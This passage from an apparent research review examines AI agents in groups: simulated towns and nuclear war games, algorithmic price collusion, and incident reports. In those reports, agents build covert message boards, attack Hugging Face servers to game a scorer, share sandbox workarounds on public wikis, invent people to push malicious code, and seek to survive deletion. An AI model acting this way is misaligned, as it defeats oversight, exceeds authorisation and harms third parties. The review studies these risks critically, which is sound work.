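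Claude's town was clearly the most orderly, but its agents hardly ever disagreed. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping, though they also credit these agents with real activity. Agents that approve nearly everything could overlook facts that only one of them knows, as groups did in the earlier experiment on sharing facts, and this wouldn't show up in the crime count.

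The models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the other agents around it, so testing a model alone is not enough. This is plausible, and the results from mixed pricing markets suggest the same. But the town had only ten agents running four models, an average of two or three agents per model, and a single quarrel could have changed how they all behaved.

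The three survivors of the mixed town also tried to replace the dead. They passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, agreed on a welcome procedure and published a letter to the newcomer. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

### How far to trust the towns

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and report that the overall pattern stayed the same. However, their detailed figures come from one representative run per town, so they don't show how much the number of crimes in the Gemini town, for example, varied between runs. The models were also not well matched, since Sonnet is mid-sized and the other three were their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The study therefore can't rank the developers, and Akkil and colleagues say they did not design it to rank models.

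The results also depend heavily on which tools the designers gave the agents and how the town's economy works, as alphai.cz points out. Without a tool for arson, for example, this count could not have included any arsons. The live news and weather make the town more realistic but harder to analyse, because Akkil and colleagues can't trace what happens over weeks to a single cause. They released their prompts and logs, so others can check the counts. When the first results appeared, aigovernancelead noted in *Emergence World* that no independent party had audited them.

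Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells systems for building and running agents, and customers may be more likely to think they need such systems after seeing other companies' models fail dramatically. This is a reason to want an outside replication, though it doesn't make the results false.

The company presented Emergence World 2 in September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports for Bloomberg that the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents accepted false claims from other agents without checking them and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. They developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

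Staged shocks are a sensible way to test agents because real ones may be too rare to wait for, but they can't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. Measuring the effect of the shocks would also require matching worlds without them, and Barkley's report includes neither such a comparison nor any frequencies. The vote to kill is still notable, given that agents in Rehm's fishing experiment almost never voted to expel a named member.

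### Simulated states

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was the best-known early program to negotiate as a state. In the game, seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Cicero combined a planning program, which predicted the other players' moves and chose its own, with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

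Cicero's developers designed it to send messages that matched its current plan, and described it as largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues found a counterexample in its games, which they report in *AI deception* (2024). Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone attacked there. The rules of Diplomacy allow this, and many human players do the same. The case is now mainly of historical interest because Cicero could only play Diplomacy.

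In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used general language models instead. Eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

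All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at times, even without a crisis at the start, and the escalation was hard to predict. The countries tended to build up their arms in response to each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. No government is likely to use such a version as an adviser, but its behaviour suggests that this training restrained the others. All five models are long out of date.

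Payne, who also worked on the evolutionary tournaments described earlier, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states in a series of crises. There were 21 games, six for each pair of different models and one for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

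At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The models threatened strategic nuclear attacks, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland, in 16 games (76 per cent), but seldom carried them out. Opponents responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw.

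The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once the conflict became serious, so an opponent that had learned to trust it would have been caught off guard. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and lost all of them, but it escalated sharply when it knew the deadline and won 75 per cent of those games. In the theory of repeated games, a known last round also removes the reason for restraint. A government that tested such a model only in open-ended exercises would have badly underestimated how sharply it escalates when it knows the deadline.

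These percentages come from 21 games with three models in one set of scenarios, so they can't provide a general probability of nuclear war. The rules also contributed to the escalation. To imitate accidents and misunderstandings, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the one a model had chosen.

### Games in which nobody is at risk

The simulations of vending machines, towns and nuclear crises may not show how models would act when the consequences are real. Language models are trained on many thrillers, business stories and accounts of war games, so they may recognise the genre and follow its usual plot. And just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work, a model may act differently in a simulated war, where nobody dies, than it would in a real one.

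TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably do the same. The burden of proof therefore belongs with anyone who wants to give an agent real money, though his reply doesn't show that the agent would behave the same way with it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation, which supports the objection. But it refused to commit insurance fraud there, so it did not treat everything in the simulation as permitted.

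The objection is also weaker for some uses, such as advising on war games. Armed forces run these games to prepare for real decisions, and a model that advised them would face this kind of hypothetical crisis. If it escalated because it was imitating the genre, its advice would still be bad.

People in war games are a fairer comparison for the models than leaders in real crises, because they don't risk anyone's life either. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined American war games from the Cold War and found that officials and other experts were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models used them in almost every game, so the absence of real danger is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the comparison is loose, because the scenarios and rules differed. Human restraint has also failed, as in the 1983 American war game Proud Prophet, which ended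 in a full nuclear exchange.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how teams drawn from 214 national security experts and language models simulating such teams responded to the same invented crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. In those discussions, the simulated players agreed with each other far too easily. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions.

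## Prices set by algorithms in real markets

Customers in real markets pay the prices that programs set, so the objection that nobody is at risk does not apply. But researchers seldom see the software that sets them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, give this as a key reason field evidence was missing for so long.

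Firms that adopt pricing software also differ from those that don't. Suppose petrol stations with software earn 12 cents a litre and stations without it earn 10. The software may have added the 2 cents, or the chains that bought it may own busier sites.

Even where software does raise prices, it can do so in several ways:

- the programs may learn to avoid competing, as the Q-learning sellers did in simulations;
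- rivals may buy from one supplier, which pools their data and may recommend the prices that earn them most as a group;
- the software may forecast demand better than a manager would, so that prices rise sooner when demand is strong and fall sooner when it is weak.

Better forecasts can help a seller that has no competitors at all, which gives researchers one way to test for them.

### German petrol stations

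Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from the prices. They counted a station as an adopter if several measures of its pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed its price, showed structural breaks (abrupt changes) within a few weeks of each other. In an earlier version of the study, about 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. The timing is good evidence that the method mostly finds adopters, although a station can change its pricing for other reasons.

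The researchers also had to account for why stations adopted the software. A station might install it just after a competitor has closed, when its margin (the gap between the retail and the wholesale price) would have risen anyway. They therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that influences whether a station adopts but should not affect its margin in any other way. When a chain decides to use software, its station in a given town becomes more likely to get it, whatever is happening in that town. The instrument would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the chain's general pricing policy.

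In a 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues reported that adoption of pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same when one station adopted and rose when both did. Their 2020 working paper put this rise at 28 per cent, a provisional figure that predates the published article by four years. The margin is a small part of the price at the pump. If a station earned 10 cents on a litre that sold for 1.50 euros, a 28 per cent higher margin would add less than 3 cents, or about 2 per cent, to the price.

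The pattern is more consistent with weaker competition than with better forecasting. Better forecasts of when drivers will pay more could also have raised margins for a station without competitors, or for the only adopter in a two-station market, but margins did not rise in either case. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude in a 2023 summary that the software may have softened competition.

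The study can't show how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned to respond to each other's price cuts or followed rules that people wrote. Clark and Ershov also discuss whether a software supplier might act as a hub through which its customers coordinate. Breaks in a station's prices don't reveal whose software it uses, so the researchers could not check whether the stations with higher margins shared a supplier.

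### Repricing software on Amazon

Programs that reprice goods on online marketplaces usually follow simple rules and do not learn. A typical rule is to charge one cent less than the cheapest competitor. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studied independent sellers on Amazon. Sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.9 per cent, and prices in their markets fell by 9.7 per cent.

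The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies to escape the price war. Suppose two programs have undercut each other from $20 to $12, and one jumps back to $20. The other, which always charges a cent less than its rival, rises to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4 per cent. A market that had the average fall and then the average rise would end up within 1 per cent of its original price, though the two estimates may not apply to the same markets.

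In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price, so prices could rise significantly if resetting became common. The cycles were fairly rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller that used a repricing tool. People designed the resetting strategy, so the cycles are not evidence that programs learn to collude. The strategy also doesn't require the rival seller's agreement, because an ordinary undercutting rule makes the rival's price follow.

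Software can also lower prices on the same platform. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) considers sellers whose programs set prices and bid for advertising. If these programs stop outbidding each other, the sellers save money and can charge less. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices can fall below the competitive level where shoppers look at few products and rise above it where they compare many.

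Amazon's actual prices are fairly weak evidence for this because, according to Zhao's slides, the researchers inferred the use of algorithms from how closely sellers' prices moved together. Prices also move together when a common cost rises or when sellers collude without software.

### Rents and a shared supplier

RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of its recommendations. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that nearly one in four multifamily rentals in the United States is priced using a RealPage algorithm.

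Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, searched conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies had adopted which pricing software, and when, so they did not have to infer adoption from prices. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, companies that used pricing software managed 34 per cent of the apartments. Nearly all of these companies used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a competing product that RealPage bought in December 2017.

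The data include the recession that followed the financial crisis, which helps to distinguish better-informed pricing from coordinated pricing. Better-informed landlords cut rents sooner when demand falls and so fill more apartments, whereas landlords who coordinate always charge at least as much as everyone else. In 2009, adopters charged almost 4 per cent less than comparable buildings without the software, which coordination alone would not produce. Their occupancy also seemed higher, but in the preferred estimate the difference was within the margin of error. From 2015 to 2018, adopters charged between 2 and 3 per cent more. This does not show coordination, because better-informed landlords would also raise rents faster in a recovery.

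Calder-Wang and Kim also compared adopters across neighbourhoods of the same city. If the software only gives landlords better information, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more landlords adopt it. If it coordinates their prices, wider adoption gives them more market power, so rents should rise and occupancy should fall. They found the second pattern. Where YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood was 50 percentage points higher, buildings that used it charged about 2 per cent more and their occupancy was 2 percentage points lower. LRO's share made no clear difference to rents or occupancy in those buildings. Higher local costs could also explain this pattern, but stronger local demand is unlikely to, because it would have raised occupancy.

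The final test uses the costs implied by two assumptions about how landlords set rents. For ten cities, the researchers estimated how renters switch between apartments when rents change. From this they calculated the markup that landlords would choose if each maximised its own profit, and the higher markup they would choose if all users of one product maximised their joint profit. They then subtracted each markup from the actual rents to get two sets of implied costs. If an assumption is right, the costs it implies should be unrelated to things that affect only markups, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

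For 2009 to 2017, this test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same product, but found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar and LRO users. After the takeover, the test could no longer clearly distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's customers from competition, perhaps because RealPage had not yet combined the two systems.

The extra markup was about $25 per apartment per month in 2019, or 1.4 per cent of the average rent in the ten cities. That is about $1.26 billion a year across the 4.2 million American apartments that use the software. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which does not follow from its own figures. Calder-Wang and Kim's conference slides put the markup at $53 a month, but that figure assumes RealPage fully coordinates the customers of both products.

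Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article published by PYMNTS that the markup is so small because capacity is fixed. When nearly every apartment is occupied, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to competitors, because the competitors have hardly any vacancies, so coordination adds little to the markup. Landlords may also leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better-paying tenant, so vacancies alone don't show that landlords are holding back supply to raise rents.

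### The RealPage lawsuits

Renters began to sue RealPage and large landlords in October 2022, and their cases ended up before one federal court in Tennessee. The court declined to treat the arrangement as straightforward price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects, and chose a more lenient standard under which judges weigh a practice's actual effect on competition. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court noted that the landlords had joined at different times, did not communicate directly, had not handed pricing over entirely to the software and had no means of enforcement. The point about enforcement resembles economists' stricter definition of collusion, which requires punishment.

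The court never had to do so at a trial. In October 2026 it gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). This equals about three and a half months of the nationwide markup implied by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, though a settlement also reflects the risk of losing in court. A legal expert said the outcome is not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

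The US Justice Department filed a separate suit in North Carolina in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when its software calculates rents, to avoid discussions based on that data at customer meetings, and to remove features that limit price decreases. The government defended the deal against criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

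RealPage's federal settlement did not require it to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A group of states is still pursuing its own claims and rejects RealPage's argument that the settlement has made them pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

The ban on non-public data addresses the problem of the shared supplier, but software can still use advertised rents. In simulations, programs were able to collude using only visible prices.

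### Firms that hire for AI pricing

In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for AI pricing across the American economy, beyond industries such as petrol and rented housing. They had no direct data on adoption, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010.

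Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and adopters' sales, employment and markups then grew faster. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, a rise of 1 percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs predicts 0.3 per cent more growth in its markup, over 1 per cent more in sales and nearly 3 per cent more in employment over the study period.

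Adams and colleagues explain these results with a model of a monopolist that does not know its demand exactly and invests in AI pricing to learn about it. A monopolist has nobody to collude with, so markups can grow without collusion. But collusion would explain the growth equally well, and successful firms may hire AI specialists and raise their markups for unrelated reasons.

Job advertisements are also a rough measure of adoption. A landlord that subscribes to RealPage's software does not need to hire an AI specialist, so its use of the software would not show up in job advertisements. Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs, according to a January 2026 bulletin from the Kansas City Fed, but it is a consultancy, so many of the people in these jobs may work on its clients' prices.

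### Which causes the data can separate

Researchers can separate the effects of better forecasts from those of weaker competition if their data include a downturn, sellers without competitors, or markets where only some sellers adopt the software. The petrol and rent studies had such data, but the study of job advertisements did not. In rented housing, the software seems to have both improved forecasts and weakened competition, so a ban on all pricing software might also have kept rents higher in the next recession.

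It is hard to tell learned collusion from coordination through a supplier. Calder-Wang and Kim found coordinated prices only among users of the same product, which points to the supplier's software but not necessarily to a deliberate policy. They suggest that the program could have been written to maximise joint profits, could have learned to do so, or could be doing so because of a statistical mistake. For example, rents and demand tend to rise together, which means that few tenants leave after an increase. A program that ignores the change in demand would underestimate how much renters care about price and recommend rents that are too high. Only someone with access to the software could tell which of these happened.

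Pooled data can change rents even when every landlord uses the data only for its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes to allow for this by working out which costs would make the observed rents consistent with competition, whatever information the landlords had. If no plausible costs fit, something else must explain the rents, such as the threat of punishment.

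### Agents built on language models

No published study of real prices seems to have isolated the effect of pricing agents built on language models. The German software dates from 2017 and the rent data end in 2019, before such agents were available. The job advertisements are more recent but don't show what kind of AI a firm uses. Language-model agents charged high prices in the laboratory, but no study is known to have found the same in market data, which may only be because nobody has been able to look.

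Researchers identified German adopters of pricing software by abrupt changes in their pricing. This method may miss a firm that replaces older software with a language-model agent, because its pricing may not change abruptly. But if the firm keeps its records, an authority could obtain the agent's instructions and written reasoning along with the prices, and rerun the model with different instructions.

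## Observed behaviour of AI agents on live systems

Unlike economists who study real prices, investigators of incidents with AI agents may have every message the agents exchanged and much of their written reasoning. But these records cover a single episode, with no comparison group of similar agents that faced the same situation alone. Incidents also become known only if someone notices and publishes them, so the known cases are not a representative sample. Case reports can establish what agents did and how they organised it, but they are weaker evidence of why the agents did it and very weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

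### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other inside OpenAI's systems. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

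The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

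An agent with an impossible task started the main message board. It worked out that the flaw it had to use could never produce the flag, noticed traces of other agents, and left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge, so the idea did not depend on a single agent.

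The next morning, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the founder shared its notes with the newcomer. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

The agents also developed rules. They named an owner for each shared file, asked others to hold off, and allowed time for vetoes. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules worked better in some cases than in others. When the owner of one shared file went silent, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over only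 when nobody objected. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead.

### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. More than a thousand agents spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, and many hoped that Hugging Face held data that would reveal how it worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

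Wijk and colleagues had a language model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
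| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR and Redwood conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since nearly all of the 100 agents mentioned the scorer and most also mentioned solutions. The tagging model put the scorer first for about 60 agents and solutions or records first for about 30, but the investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail. METR and Redwood's reading also better explains the behaviour of agents that were already sure their task had no solution.

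The agents generally understood that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A third refused to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Despite this understanding, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part.

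### Giving up one's own task

A cheat that worked on every task would have helped all the agents, including those that had done nothing to find it. Each agent therefore had a reason to leave the work to others, as three agents did in Huang and colleagues' project experiment. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some left notes for the others as their time ran out.

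Some agents went further and risked their own tasks for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that might end their runs. Some recruiters pressured them. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent seems to have gone through with the experiment.

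The agents that made these sacrifices may have given up less than it appears. Agents that had already seen the flag expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did next. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit. The agents often expressed goodwill towards their "peers" in their reasoning, but at least some also considered what they themselves stood to lose.

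### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI names three causes: impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. It has good evidence for the first. The 198 tasks that no model has solved made up 22 per cent of all 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also joined the board more often.

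The company also believes its training played a part. It trains its leading models to hand work to subordinate agents and to exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases, models in training improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and the training then reinforced this. In May 2026, for example, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. In one training run behind the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases rose sharply. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the compromised system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages there, but agents were leaving new ones two days later.

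According to Anderson's essay on recent incidents, OpenAI believes this training led agents to defer to other agents. OpenAI's report makes the weaker claim that collaboration spread to settings where it didn't belong. The explanation is plausible in either form, but nobody has tested it. To do so, OpenAI would have to train two models, identical except that only one had the collaboration tool, and count how often each improvised a channel. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

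### How unusual the conditions were

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. Some had enough budget to run for days. Few customers would launch tens of thousands of such agents at once and give them many impossible tasks.

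OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its production setup can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, which matters when applying the incident to ordinary use. However, this is the company's own figure, and a rate per agent may understate the risk when agents can recruit each other, since one agent's note started the board that 1,200 agents used.

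The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so the investigators could describe in detail what happened there but could not compare those agents with the many more that never found it.

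### A second message board

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), agents meant only to read the web found that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks helping each other with a test. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a German programming site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, about five messages per name.

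The agents shared answers, studied the environment they were running in and passed on ways around its restrictions. Fortune (2026) compares this to the Hugging Face incident, where agents also used a shared system as a message board to cheat on a test. The outside researchers could read the agents' wiki posts but not their instructions or private reasoning, which may be why accounts differ even on what the task was. Ars Technica says it was probably a test of hacking ability, while the researchers' own summary, quoted by Kottke (2026), calls it a web research task. The researchers' description deserves more weight because they read the posts.

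The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is circumstantial but fairly good. The agents said they did, and about 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. But many other companies also use Azure, and an agent can be wrong about who runs it.

Outsiders found the board only in late August, months after the activity, according to TechSpot. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding more sites once the report was out. Fortune (2026) later reported that these included a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher, with close to 30 edits between May and July, and text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. The number of known cases jumped within days because more people were searching for traces that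 were already there.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. Clark works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. The two boards are weak evidence for a trend, because both seem to come from one company's models within a few months, and those models may have learned this behaviour in the same training. A similar finding with another developer's model would strengthen the evidence.

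### Messages between test runs in Britain

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during cyber challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

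In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Coordination between agents was more limited. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

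Mythos 5 comes from a different developer, so unauthorised contact between agents is not limited to models trained by OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work with subordinate agents.

AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 agents acted without authorisation in 9 of their 43 runs, and Sol agents in 1 of 35. One agent took most of these actions in a sustained effort, and what it left online changed the situation for later agents, so the runs were not independent trials. When agents in different runs can reach each other, the number of runs with unauthorised actions no longer measures a single agent's tendency to take them.

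The conditions were again unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so that mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

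### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks deliberately trying to provoke incidents with six agents. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat server and full use of their own computers, and they didn't need approval for each action. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The website *Agent Failure Taxonomy* lists the 16 cases the team documented, of which ten were failures and six were examples of protective or helpful behaviour.

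Most of the failures involved one agent and a person who misled it. An agent called Ash disabled its owner's email while trying to protect a stranger's secret. Another gave away private data when a request left out the word that had made it refuse before. The researchers' attacks spread from agent to agent in only a few cases. Ash adopted rules that a user had secretly altered and passed them on to other agents. In another case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before both stopped on their own.

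The agents also protected each other. Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, had the same owner. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them, warned Mira and explained the danger. Without being told to, the two then agreed on a more cautious policy. They also rejected a message from someone posing as their owner, but they checked his identity on the chat server, where an impostor could have fooled them just as easily. Two agents that rely on the same faulty check can also reinforce each other's mistakes.

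The attacks were deliberate and the researchers chose which cases to write up, so the ten failures and six successes can't be used to estimate how often such agents fail. The warning is a single episode between two copies of one model, but it does show that contact between agents can make them more careful.

### Who is speaking on Moltbook

In one of the attacks, a researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash invented an emergency. Ash sent the researcher's false accusations to its whole contact list and tried to post them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Readers there would have seen an agent raising an alarm, with no sign that a person was behind it.

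The same doubt applies to anything on the network, including the posts that attracted press coverage. An agent may post because it came across a subject while working, because its owner told it to post something, or because its owner dictated the text. All three can produce the same words, so researchers cannot tell from the posts alone how many were autonomous. They would also need the owners' instructions and the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues had such records for the Hugging Face incident and could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it and the reasoning behind it. Without such records, a conversation on Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do when left to themselves.

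### Does a group make its members worse?

Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. He bases this on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents and on an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a hacking group divided the work among Claude agents so that the separate tasks looked harmless. A check on any one agent could easily miss the harm, which came from the combination of tasks.

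The Hugging Face incident supports Anderson's point about abilities. Agents used discoveries others had posted, and Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar skill would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. But the group never found the general cheat it was looking for, and some of the coordination may only have distracted its members. Anderson also cites theoretical work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in which agents that each accept human correction form a group that does not accept it.

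He also claims that the group worsened the conduct of its individual members, but the evidence for this is weaker. He quotes an agent that reasoned it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it. Participation among agents on the board also rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent within hours after one of them showed that a way in worked. Peer influence may explain the rise, but the agents had also just learned that the attack could succeed, and they may already have been willing to join once they knew that.

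Selection makes the problem worse, because agents seldom found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson acknowledges this and calls the strength of the spread "not yet clear". An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some agents the board and others a plain file with the same technical information but no sign of other agents, then comparing how many in each group joined the attack. If both groups joined equally often, the board would have spread knowledge but not bad conduct.

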